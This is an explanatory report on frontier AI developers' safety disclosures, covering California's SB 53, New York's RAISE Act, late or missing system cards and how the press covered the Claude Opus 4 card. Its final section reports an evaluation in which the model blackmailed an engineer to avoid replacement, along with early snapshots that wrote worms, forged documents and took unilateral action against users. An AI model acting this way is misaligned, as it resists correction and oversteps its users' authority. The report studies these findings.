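# Public scrutiny of frontier AI developers' safety disclosures and whether it deters misreporting

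## What AI developers must publish, and how publication could deter false reports

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they take. They began doing so voluntarily, but since 1 January 2026 a California statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has required it of the largest of them. The companies post the documents on their own websites. They don't have to send them to anyone, and no official has to approve them before a model goes on sale. If anyone outside a company keeps these documents accurate, it is mostly the journalists, researchers, campaign groups, competitors and, occasionally, state lawyers who choose to read them. Evidence on how much such readers notice, and whether developers write differently because of them,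 is patchy for AI but better for older kinds of disclosure, such as company accounts and pollution registers.

A *safety framework* is a developer's standing document on how it will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. A *system card*, called a model card at some companies, describes one model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran, their results and the safeguards the developer added. A *risk report* is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a given time. Someone checking for false statements has to treat these documents differently, because a framework consists largely of promises, which prove false only if the developer breaks them, while a system card consists largely of claims about completed tests, which are already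 true or false when published.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts duties on two categories of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

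The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the act lists: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, for example, would usually not be a claim about catastrophic risk.

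A large frontier developer must post a safety framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would treat a capability as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must post the new version with a justification within 30 days.

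Every frontier developer must also post a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report can contain little more than basic details such as the release date, contact information, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement. The act entitles the public to summaries of the assessments but not to the assessments themselves, and it does not require a risk report as such.

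Some material goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers, large or small, report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The Legislature exempted these submissions from the state's public-records law, reasoning that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise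 the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will report on incidents annually, in anonymised and aggregated form. Outside readers therefore cannot compare a company's public statements with what it told the state.

Developers may also redact parts of what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No agency is responsible for checking redactions before publication.

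The provision that matters most for deterrence prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of its framework or its compliance with it. The ban is not confined to the documents the act requires, so on its face it also covers blog posts and executives' interviews. It exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless claim is not exempt. But the science of testing AI models is young and frameworks contain plenty of loose wording, so a developer will often be able to argue that its reading was reasonable.

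A large frontier developer that violates the act can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so injured people, rival companies and campaign groups cannot sue under the act over a false safety claim. The watchdog that filed the first complaint under the act, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, could only ask the Attorney General to step in. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

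A company at the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in under 18 hours. The cap applies per violation, and the act does not define how to count violations, so a developer that repeats a false claim in several documents might be fined several times as much. Even that would be small relative to the company's revenue. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passage.

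### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The ban on false statements and its exception also match. The differences are in penalties, reporting and rulemaking. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The confidential reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may also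 write rules, and the bill says it could consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's act gives no agency an equivalent power. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In Europe, most of the detail goes to a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that a developer can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also give the office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on the market, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim version. The report combines the contents of a system card with those of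 a risk report. It includes a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, all the relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use those samples to begin checking whether a score fits the model's behaviour.

The European public gets much less. Signatories publish summarised versions, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They need not publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Europeans can, however, read whatever a developer posts online to satisfy California. The European approach relies on the AI Office, which has the full file and the authority to ask for more, whereas California relies on an unlimited number of readers with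 summaries.

### Posting a document and delivering it

Both American laws provide *open access*, meaning anyone may read the document but must go and find it. The alternative is a *duty to distribute*, which requires the discloser to send the information to particular people or put it where they already look. For example, a water company that must mail every customer a report on contaminants has a duty to distribute. If it may just post the report on its website, customers have open access but may well not know the report exists.

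US securities law shows how a regulator can define access to a document as delivery of it. A company that sells new shares to the public has to give buyers a prospectus, a document describing the business and its risks, and for decades this meant delivering a copy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted new rules in a July 2005 release. The law firm Parker Poe (2005) explained to clients that a company no longer had to deliver a hard copy of the final prospectus between pricing the shares and closing the sale, as long as it filed the document on time in EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Lawyers, including the firm Cooley, call this principle "access equals delivery".

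The SEC did not treat filing as equivalent to delivery in every case. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delivery of prospectuses*, excludes most registered investment funds, business combinations such as mergers, and offerings on Form S-8, the form for shares that companies issue to their own employees. A seller must also actually send the prospectus to use an exemption for extra written sales material that applies only if the buyer has already had the prospectus. Under SEC guidance reprinted by the accounting firm PwC, a prospectus "only filed" does not count as "sent or given" for that purpose. Where the rule applies, filing discharges the seller's duty, though everyone involved understands that the buyer may never have seen the prospectus.

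SB 53 does not treat published documents as delivered, because it names no recipients for them. It also provides no central database like EDGAR, where investors can find all company filings with their dates and researchers can count how often the filings are opened. Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards on their own sites, and each company controls whether old versions stay up.

### The case for publication

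Anthropic, which the California law covers, made the supporters' case in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), nearly three months before the governor signed SB 53. It argued that nobody yet knows what good safety rules for AI would look like. Evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a legislature that prescribed particular tests would soon be requiring the wrong ones. Disclosure can start now, and it lets researchers, governments and the public see what companies do and tell responsible practice from irresponsible. It also gives policymakers evidence on whether they need stricter rules. Requiring disclosure prevents backsliding, since a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, perhaps just as its models become more dangerous.

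Anthropic also wanted the law to forbid developers from lying about whether they comply with their frameworks, as much to protect employees as to allow fines. If such a lie is illegal, an employee who reports it is reporting a violation of law, so existing whistleblower protections apply. The proposal went further than California's SB 53 in one respect, by requiring developers to certify that they were complying with their published frameworks. A certification is a claim that can be false, while SB 53 requires a company to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, which leaves it more room to be vague.

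Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it already published the documents it wanted the law to require. The rule would change little for Anthropic and would bind competitors who published less. But legislators reached similar conclusions. The California Legislature declared in its findings for SB 53 that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", and that voluntary reporting had been neither consistent nor sufficient across developers. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes that law as regulating mainly through transparency instead of prescribed technical safeguards.

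Most of this argument is about informing people, and it assumes that what developers publish is true. The penalty for false statements is meant to ensure this, but it can do so only if several steps succeed in sequence.

### From publication to deterrence

Suppose a developer is considering a false sentence in a system card, for instance that it completed a test which it in fact cut short. Publication deters the developer from writing that sentence only if all of the following hold:

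1. Someone outside the company reads the document.
2. That reader notices that the sentence is false.
3. The reader makes it known, to the press, the Attorney General or the public at large.
4. The developer pays for it, in fines or otherwise.
5. The developer expected all this when it chose its words.

The second step looks hardest. A reader can compare a system card with the developer's framework, earlier documents and the released model's behaviour, but not with the test logs, which stay inside the company. Even careful outsiders therefore can't detect a false statement that contradicts nothing public unless an employee talks. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Journalists are not on that list, so the protected reports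 go to officials or company insiders rather than to the public.

Deterrence, the fifth step, is also different from catching false reports afterwards. When a reader exposes a falsehood, scrutiny has detected it but failed to deter it. If readers expose few falsehoods, that could mean either that developers are honest or that readers are missing false reports.

Economists put the first four steps into a simple product. Each probability is conditional on the step before:

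> expected fine = P(someone reads) × P(reader notices) × P(authorities act) × fine

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 chance that a competent outsider reads the relevant page, a 0.1 chance that this reader notices the falsehood, and a 0.2 chance that a complaint follows and the Attorney General acts on it and wins. If the fine is the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $18,000, which is too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. Raising the chance of a read from 0.9 to 1 adds only $2,000, whereas doubling the chance of noticing doubles the expected fine to $36,000. Even if all three probabilities were 1, the fine for the violation would be at most $1 million, which could easily be worth paying if the lie let the developer release a model a few weeks earlier.

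The fine is not the only possible cost, however. Customers may leave, investors may demand better terms, good researchers may go elsewhere, and legislators may lose patience. Losses of this kind do not need the Attorney General. They need the falsehood to become public and people to care. Write *R* for the reputational loss and suppose, again by pure invention, that it is $50 million, and that a reader who notices the falsehood has a 0.5 chance of making the story stick:

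> expected cost = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.2 × $1 million + 0.5 × $50 million) = $2,268,000

The fine now accounts for less than 1% of the total. If the lie were worth $10 million to the developer, *R* would have to be about $222 million for the expected cost to equal the gain. The argument for deterrence by publication therefore depends almost entirely on *R*, which no statute sets, and on the developer's estimate of *R*, which might be much too high or much too low.

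Truthfully reporting an alarming test result can also hurt a developer's reputation, and it may lose customers. The more people read system cards, the more a developer stands to gain by softening such a result, although getting caught would also do it more harm. A developer can also respond by writing less that anyone could check, using claims that are hard to falsify, such as "We conducted extensive testing." Publication could therefore reduce the number of outright lies but make the documents less informative.

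### False reports and missing reports

Everything so far concerns *misreporting*, which is a false or misleading statement in a disclosure, including an omission that makes the rest misleading. *Non-reporting*, where a developer publishes a required document late or not at all, is a different offence. A reader can spot it by checking the developer's website against the model's release date, so the chance of noticing is close to 1, compared with 0.1 in the invented example. The good-faith exception does not protect the developer here, because it applies only to statements.

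The California Legislature lists failing to publish, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework as separate violations under the same $1 million cap. A developer that skips a test its framework promised has broken the framework. It has misreported nothing if it admits this in the system card, but claiming full compliance there would be a second, much less visible violation. A record of late and missing system cards is therefore good evidence of whether developers publish when they should, but weak evidence of whether what they publish is true.

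## Safety reports published late or not at all: Gemini 2.5 Pro and after

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, on 25 March 2025. It claimed that the model beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no system card. Google had made promises, but no law required a system card at the time, so publicity was the only leverage available to the critics who pursued the case over the next five months.

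Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three fairly specific promises that Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish a report, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

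### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported the missing card within days. Its author compared Google's launch announcement with the White House pledge, noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement, and asked Google DeepMind for comment, but received no reply before publication. Fortune covered the story on 9 April in an article by Nolan and Kahn.

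Google's explanation changed. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because this was an "experimental" release. She said Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes a card at the production launch. But TIME later pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before she spoke.

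Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and contained little about safety tests. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations, and concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It seems to have published an even longer report in late June. A spokesperson called the accusation that Google had broken its promises "inaccurate" and said that the company would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

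Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the thin April card. Either Google hadn't finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it had finished them and had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Under the first explanation, the public would have been using a model whose dangers nobody had properly measured, while under the second, outsiders would only have learned the results late. The word "forthcoming" and the release of a short card three weeks later are consistent with both explanations.

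It was also unclear whether Google had broken its pledges. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* acknowledged an argument that the White House pledge never required a company to publish a model card on release day. By Google's definition, the April card was early because the model was still a "preview". The passages that critics quoted from the pledges set no deadline, so Google could deny a breach without disputing the dates.

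The campaign group PauseAI UK tried to close this gap with an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), released on 29 August, 157 days after the launch. The group asked Google DeepMind's chief executive to define deployment so that it covers any publicly accessible model, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. Sixty parliamentarians had signed when the press reported the letter, and the number later rose to 63, though none of them could fine Google or compel it to answer. The signatories include MPs and members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and some signed after PauseAI volunteers emailed them.

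Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes its statement, which gave no timetable and no new definition of deployment. The statement said that Google's models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release, although most readers would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested it before then. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

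That answer is arguably the campaign's most useful result. Anyone could see that the card was missing, which was a case of non-reporting. The statement about the institute came closer to misreporting, because it would give readers a false belief even though Google could defend the wording. Readers could not have discovered this from Google's documents, since the April update mentioned third-party testers without naming them. It came out because a journalist asked about timing and the company chose to answer.

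### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, while Google's card was still missing. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not publish a system card for the model because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". On 16 April, OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The company evidently thought it was enough to publish a card for its strongest models.

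This argument has some merit, since a weaker model usually adds little danger to a market that already contains a stronger one. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its older GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks that fell below its threshold for withholding a model, and that without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, similarly told TechCrunch that the better a model performs, the more it needs a safety report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, observed that the norms were voluntary, so each company could decide whether to publish.

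TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) also reports that critics faulted OpenAI in December 2024 for a safety report containing benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it had put on sale. A reader who only checked that the report existed would have missed this.

California's SB 53 has since set its threshold by the computing power used to train a model, not by how the model ranks among the developer's other models, so OpenAI's 2025 explanation would not by itself excuse a missing report under that law. But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders would have a hard time checking a company's claim that a model fell below the threshold.

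xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no explanation at all. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, and its representatives did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said publicly that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, without giving results. That prompted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, to ask which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly, in remarks reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Marks called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained too, according to Futurism. Both men worked for competitors, and Barak's employer had itself skipped a card three months earlier.

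After critics had spent the summer asking for documents, xAI published its first model card that August, together with a finished safety framework. The critics' main complaint then became the contents. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices, criticized the framework in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. To address the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, xAI would accept any model that was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which in the author's view has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The author reported no reply from xAI.

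### Why a missing report is easy to catch

Noticing that a safety report is missing takes no technical knowledge. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who reviews new models on his blog, had noted by 10 July that Grok 4 had no model card (Willison, 2025). He didn't have to test the model or read anything from xAI beyond its announcements. By contrast, catching the December 2024 discrepancy at OpenAI required knowing which version of the model the company had tested and which it had shipped.

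Other companies' habits also make a missing safety report easier to notice. When most developers publish a report at launch, readers know when to expect one, and rivals' staff can point to their own employers' reports. Developers accused of missing a report therefore seldom argue about whether it exists. Google and OpenAI argued instead that a report wasn't due yet or wasn't required for that kind of model.

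Even so, outsiders often get this wrong. On 29 August 2025, TIME stated that xAI had not released any safety report for Grok 4, a claim that was either already out of date or became so within two days. In July 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) claimed that xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, had launched Grok 4.5 without a card. That may have been true on launch day, but a card was online by 17 July. On 13 August the same obscure news site, Forkast, repeated the charge in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), which called Grok 4.6 the second release in a row with no card. By then the Grok 4.5 card had been online for almost four weeks, and the Grok 4.6 card was online that same day.

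A central register like the SEC's EDGAR would prevent most of these errors. Without one, a critic has to search the developer's website and guess when to stop looking. SpaceXAI has two copies of its Grok 4.5 card at different addresses, with slightly different wording.

### Whether the delays got shorter

If criticism worked, companies should have published their reports with less delay afterward. Press accounts and the companies' own documents show the delay, or at least set limits on it, for eight releases, six before SB 53 took effect and two after. For the two most recent, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the Grok 4.5 launch on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says Grok 4.6 reached the European market on 12 August.

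| SB 53 in force | Model | Released | First safety report | Gap in days | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 | TIME |
| No | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (fuller version 28 April) | 22 (34) | TIME |
| No | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No report | TechCrunch |
| No | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 | Kahn and Nolan |
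| No | xAI Grok 4 | By 10 July 2025 | August 2025 | About 22 to 52 | Willison; AI Lab Watch |
| No | OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 | TIME |
| Yes | xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | By 17 July 2026 | At most 9 | Axios; SpaceXAI |
| Yes | xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | At most 1 | SpaceXAI; SpaceXAI |

xAI's delay shrank from weeks to days, and the law is an obvious candidate for the cause. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and wrote into it that the framework complied with the act. But the company had started publishing cards earlier. It had one for Grok 4 in August 2025 and documentation for Grok 4.1 by the end of that year, which is also when it would have begun preparing for the law. Public criticism, the approaching statute and a growing company's ordinary catching-up all predict the same improvement.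 Nor do the figures establish that xAI now complies. A card for Grok 4.5 that came even one day late would have broken SB 53, and a bound of nine days can't rule that out.

OpenAI's practice changed little. It published a system card for o3 and o4-mini within a day of their release, in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1. The same-day report for GPT-5 in August therefore continued what it already did for its leading models, and isn't evidence that critics had changed its mind about less capable models.

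Google documented its next flagship, Gemini 3, including its assessment of severe risks. But the table contains nothing from Google after SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the company has stopped publishing late. Delay would matter more now because new models replace old ones so quickly. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, described the company's record pace with its smaller models. At roughly one release a month, publishing each model card 22 days late would leave every model undocumented for most of its time as the newest Flash model.

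The clearest case of a developer acting under pressure is Google's release of testers' names to TIME, five months late. Apart from that, the critics may mainly have supplied an argument for legislation. Transformer concluded in March 2025 that only regulation would make companies behave, and Bankston called in April for enforceable transparency rules. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The critics may have influenced this, but legislators were considering the bill before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

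### Public scores

A single missing model card makes news for a week or two. Several groups have tried to keep up the pressure by publishing grades for developers, so that a company with poor disclosure continues to look bad beside its competitors.

The best-known academic effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its researchers split disclosure into separate questions, score each one and give their reasons. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* begins with how the company acquired its training data, for which xAI gets 0 because it disclosed nothing about this. That score could reflect commercial secrecy rather than an attempt to hide danger, so the index is only a loose measure of safety reporting.

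The May 2024 edition used information that developers supplied directly. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, credit this approach with depth and accuracy but note that it depends on developers' cooperation. This dependence also makes scores harder to compare between years, because a company that stops answering the researchers' questions can score lower even if its website hasn't changed. A lower average could then mean that developers had become more secretive in general or only that they were less willing to help Stanford.

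Mamirov and colleagues avoided the problem by using only public information. For each of 50 models, their software searches the web for documentation on 23 topics. Three language models then label the coverage of each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Safety evaluations and critical risks together make up 45% of the score. Evaluating all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI was among the top scorers, at about 80%.

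A different group scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI and gave xAI's 16% (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

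Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately aspirational. To estimate what was already feasible, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the good practices its competitors had already written down would score 54%, three times the median.

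The largest shortfalls are in what an outsider would need to hold a company to its word. No company scored more than 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it hadn't thought of. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven of the twelve got 0% for involving internal auditors. For measures against losing control of a model, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. A developer can safely claim to comply with a framework this vague because it is hard to violate.

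xAI's scores of 80% and 16% measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues measured whether documentation covers a topic, while Stelling and colleagues measured how firmly a framework commits the company. Neither measured whether what the company wrote is true. Stelling and colleagues say that a company with strong promises and poor follow-through could score too high, and they cite Grok 4, which xAI released without a card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported another apparent breach soon after xAI published its August 2025 framework, involving Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Readers found both by comparing xAI's promises with its conduct, which scoring the text alone could not do.

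SaferAI had a conflict of interest in rating G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, because it had helped write G42's framework. The ranking also depends on what is assessed. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind when SaferAI rated the wording of their frameworks, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, assesses companies more broadly, using 33 indicators across six areas of company practice. In its Summer 2025 index, it found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent but no major developer was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI.

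Little is known about whether any of these scores changed what a company did. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. For instance, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds that the company removed from the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. xAI probably would not have removed the thresholds if it had cared mainly about its ranking, though it may have cared more about not breaching its own limits.

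SaferAI's earlier results can't settle the question either. Its 2024 edition graded all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, but it now grades only the framework. A company's score could therefore change between editions even if its documents stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the criteria fixed from now on. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after they had finished scoring, which allows a first test: grading the new version on the same 65 criteria would show whether its commitments became firmer or looser. Showing that the earlier score caused the change would require further evidence, such as evidence that Anthropic fixed the particular weaknesses SaferAI had pointed out and left comparable ones alone.

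## Who reads a safety report: the Claude Opus 4 system card

Anthropic published a system card when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, so readers argued about the report's contents rather than its absence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) is about 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for the company's previous model, but most of the headlines came from three short paragraphs on page 27.

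### The blackmail test and the rest of the card

Six chapters contain test results on harmful requests, misuse of the model when it operates a computer, alignment (whether the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), the model's possible welfare, cheating on programming tasks, and the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's safety framework. The alignment assessment was Anthropic's first, and the company described it as a pilot.

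The blackmail test was part of that assessment. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

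Anthropic wrote that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the company designed a scenario in which the model's only other option was to accept replacement. The 84% therefore measures how often the model blackmails someone when limited to those two options, and is weak evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office. The passage doesn't give the number of runs or reproduce the emails, so readers couldn't repeat the test or judge how leading it was.

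Anthropic used the words "most concerning" for a different finding, the willingness of the versions it tested to obey harmful system prompts. One early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, searched simulated dark-web markets for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, made several other changes, and concluded that it had largely fixed the problem.

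The company had also hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to assess an early snapshot. Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to the same problem with harmful system prompts and believed that the finished model behaved much like others already in use. But it acknowledged on page 31 that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. Anthropic thus disclosed the kind of mismatch between tested and released versions that critics had faulted OpenAI for.

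### From the card to the headlines

Some of the earliest critics reacted to a post on X and may never have opened the card. On launch day Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted that if the model thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. The card reports this behavior only when the user is engaged in serious wrongdoing, the model has access to a command line, and its system prompt includes something like "take initiative".

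VentureBeat reported heavy criticism from users and rival developers, including a co-founder of Nous Research, which builds open-source models. One entrepreneur said he would never give the model access to his computer. VentureBeat quoted the card's full paragraph on the behaviour, but it initially called the behaviour a "feature" and had to correct the article.

The blackmail test reached a wider audience. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails but omitted that the test left the model only two options. Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) explained the two options, but many people would take its headline as a forecast about their own use of the product. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also included Anthropic's overall conclusion that its concerns did not amount to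 a major new risk.

Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* explained the set-up but presented Apollo's finding as if it applied to the finished model. It also linked Anthropic's stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to the model's "concerning behavior", but Anthropic had adopted them because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nolan's (2025) *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* gave the fullest account, calling the test "highly contrived" and reporting the missing dataset.

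| Coverage | Test left only two options | Anthropic told the model to weigh long-term consequences | Apollo tested an early version | Early versions obeyed harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Omitted | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| Nolan | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| BBC | Included | Included | Apollo not mentioned | Omitted |
| Fox Business | Included | Included | Omitted | Omitted |
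| Shibu | Included | Omitted | Apollo not mentioned | Omitted |

Four of the five articles therefore included the most important limitation of the blackmail test. The more serious omission was the finding that Anthropic considered most concerning, a lapse in fine-tuning, which only Nolan reported. The others may have left it out because it made a less interesting story than the office affair in the blackmail test.

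Some outlets also quoted the card's words accurately but left out the qualifications. Axios quoted Apollo's statement that the early snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms and forge legal documents, but ended the quotation before Apollo's caveat that these attempts would probably not have worked. Quartz quoted Anthropic as saying it could make every snapshot act inappropriately for self-preservation. Quartz dropped the start of that sentence, which limited the claim to extreme situations and to prompts that encourage strategic reasoning.

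### Anthropic's response

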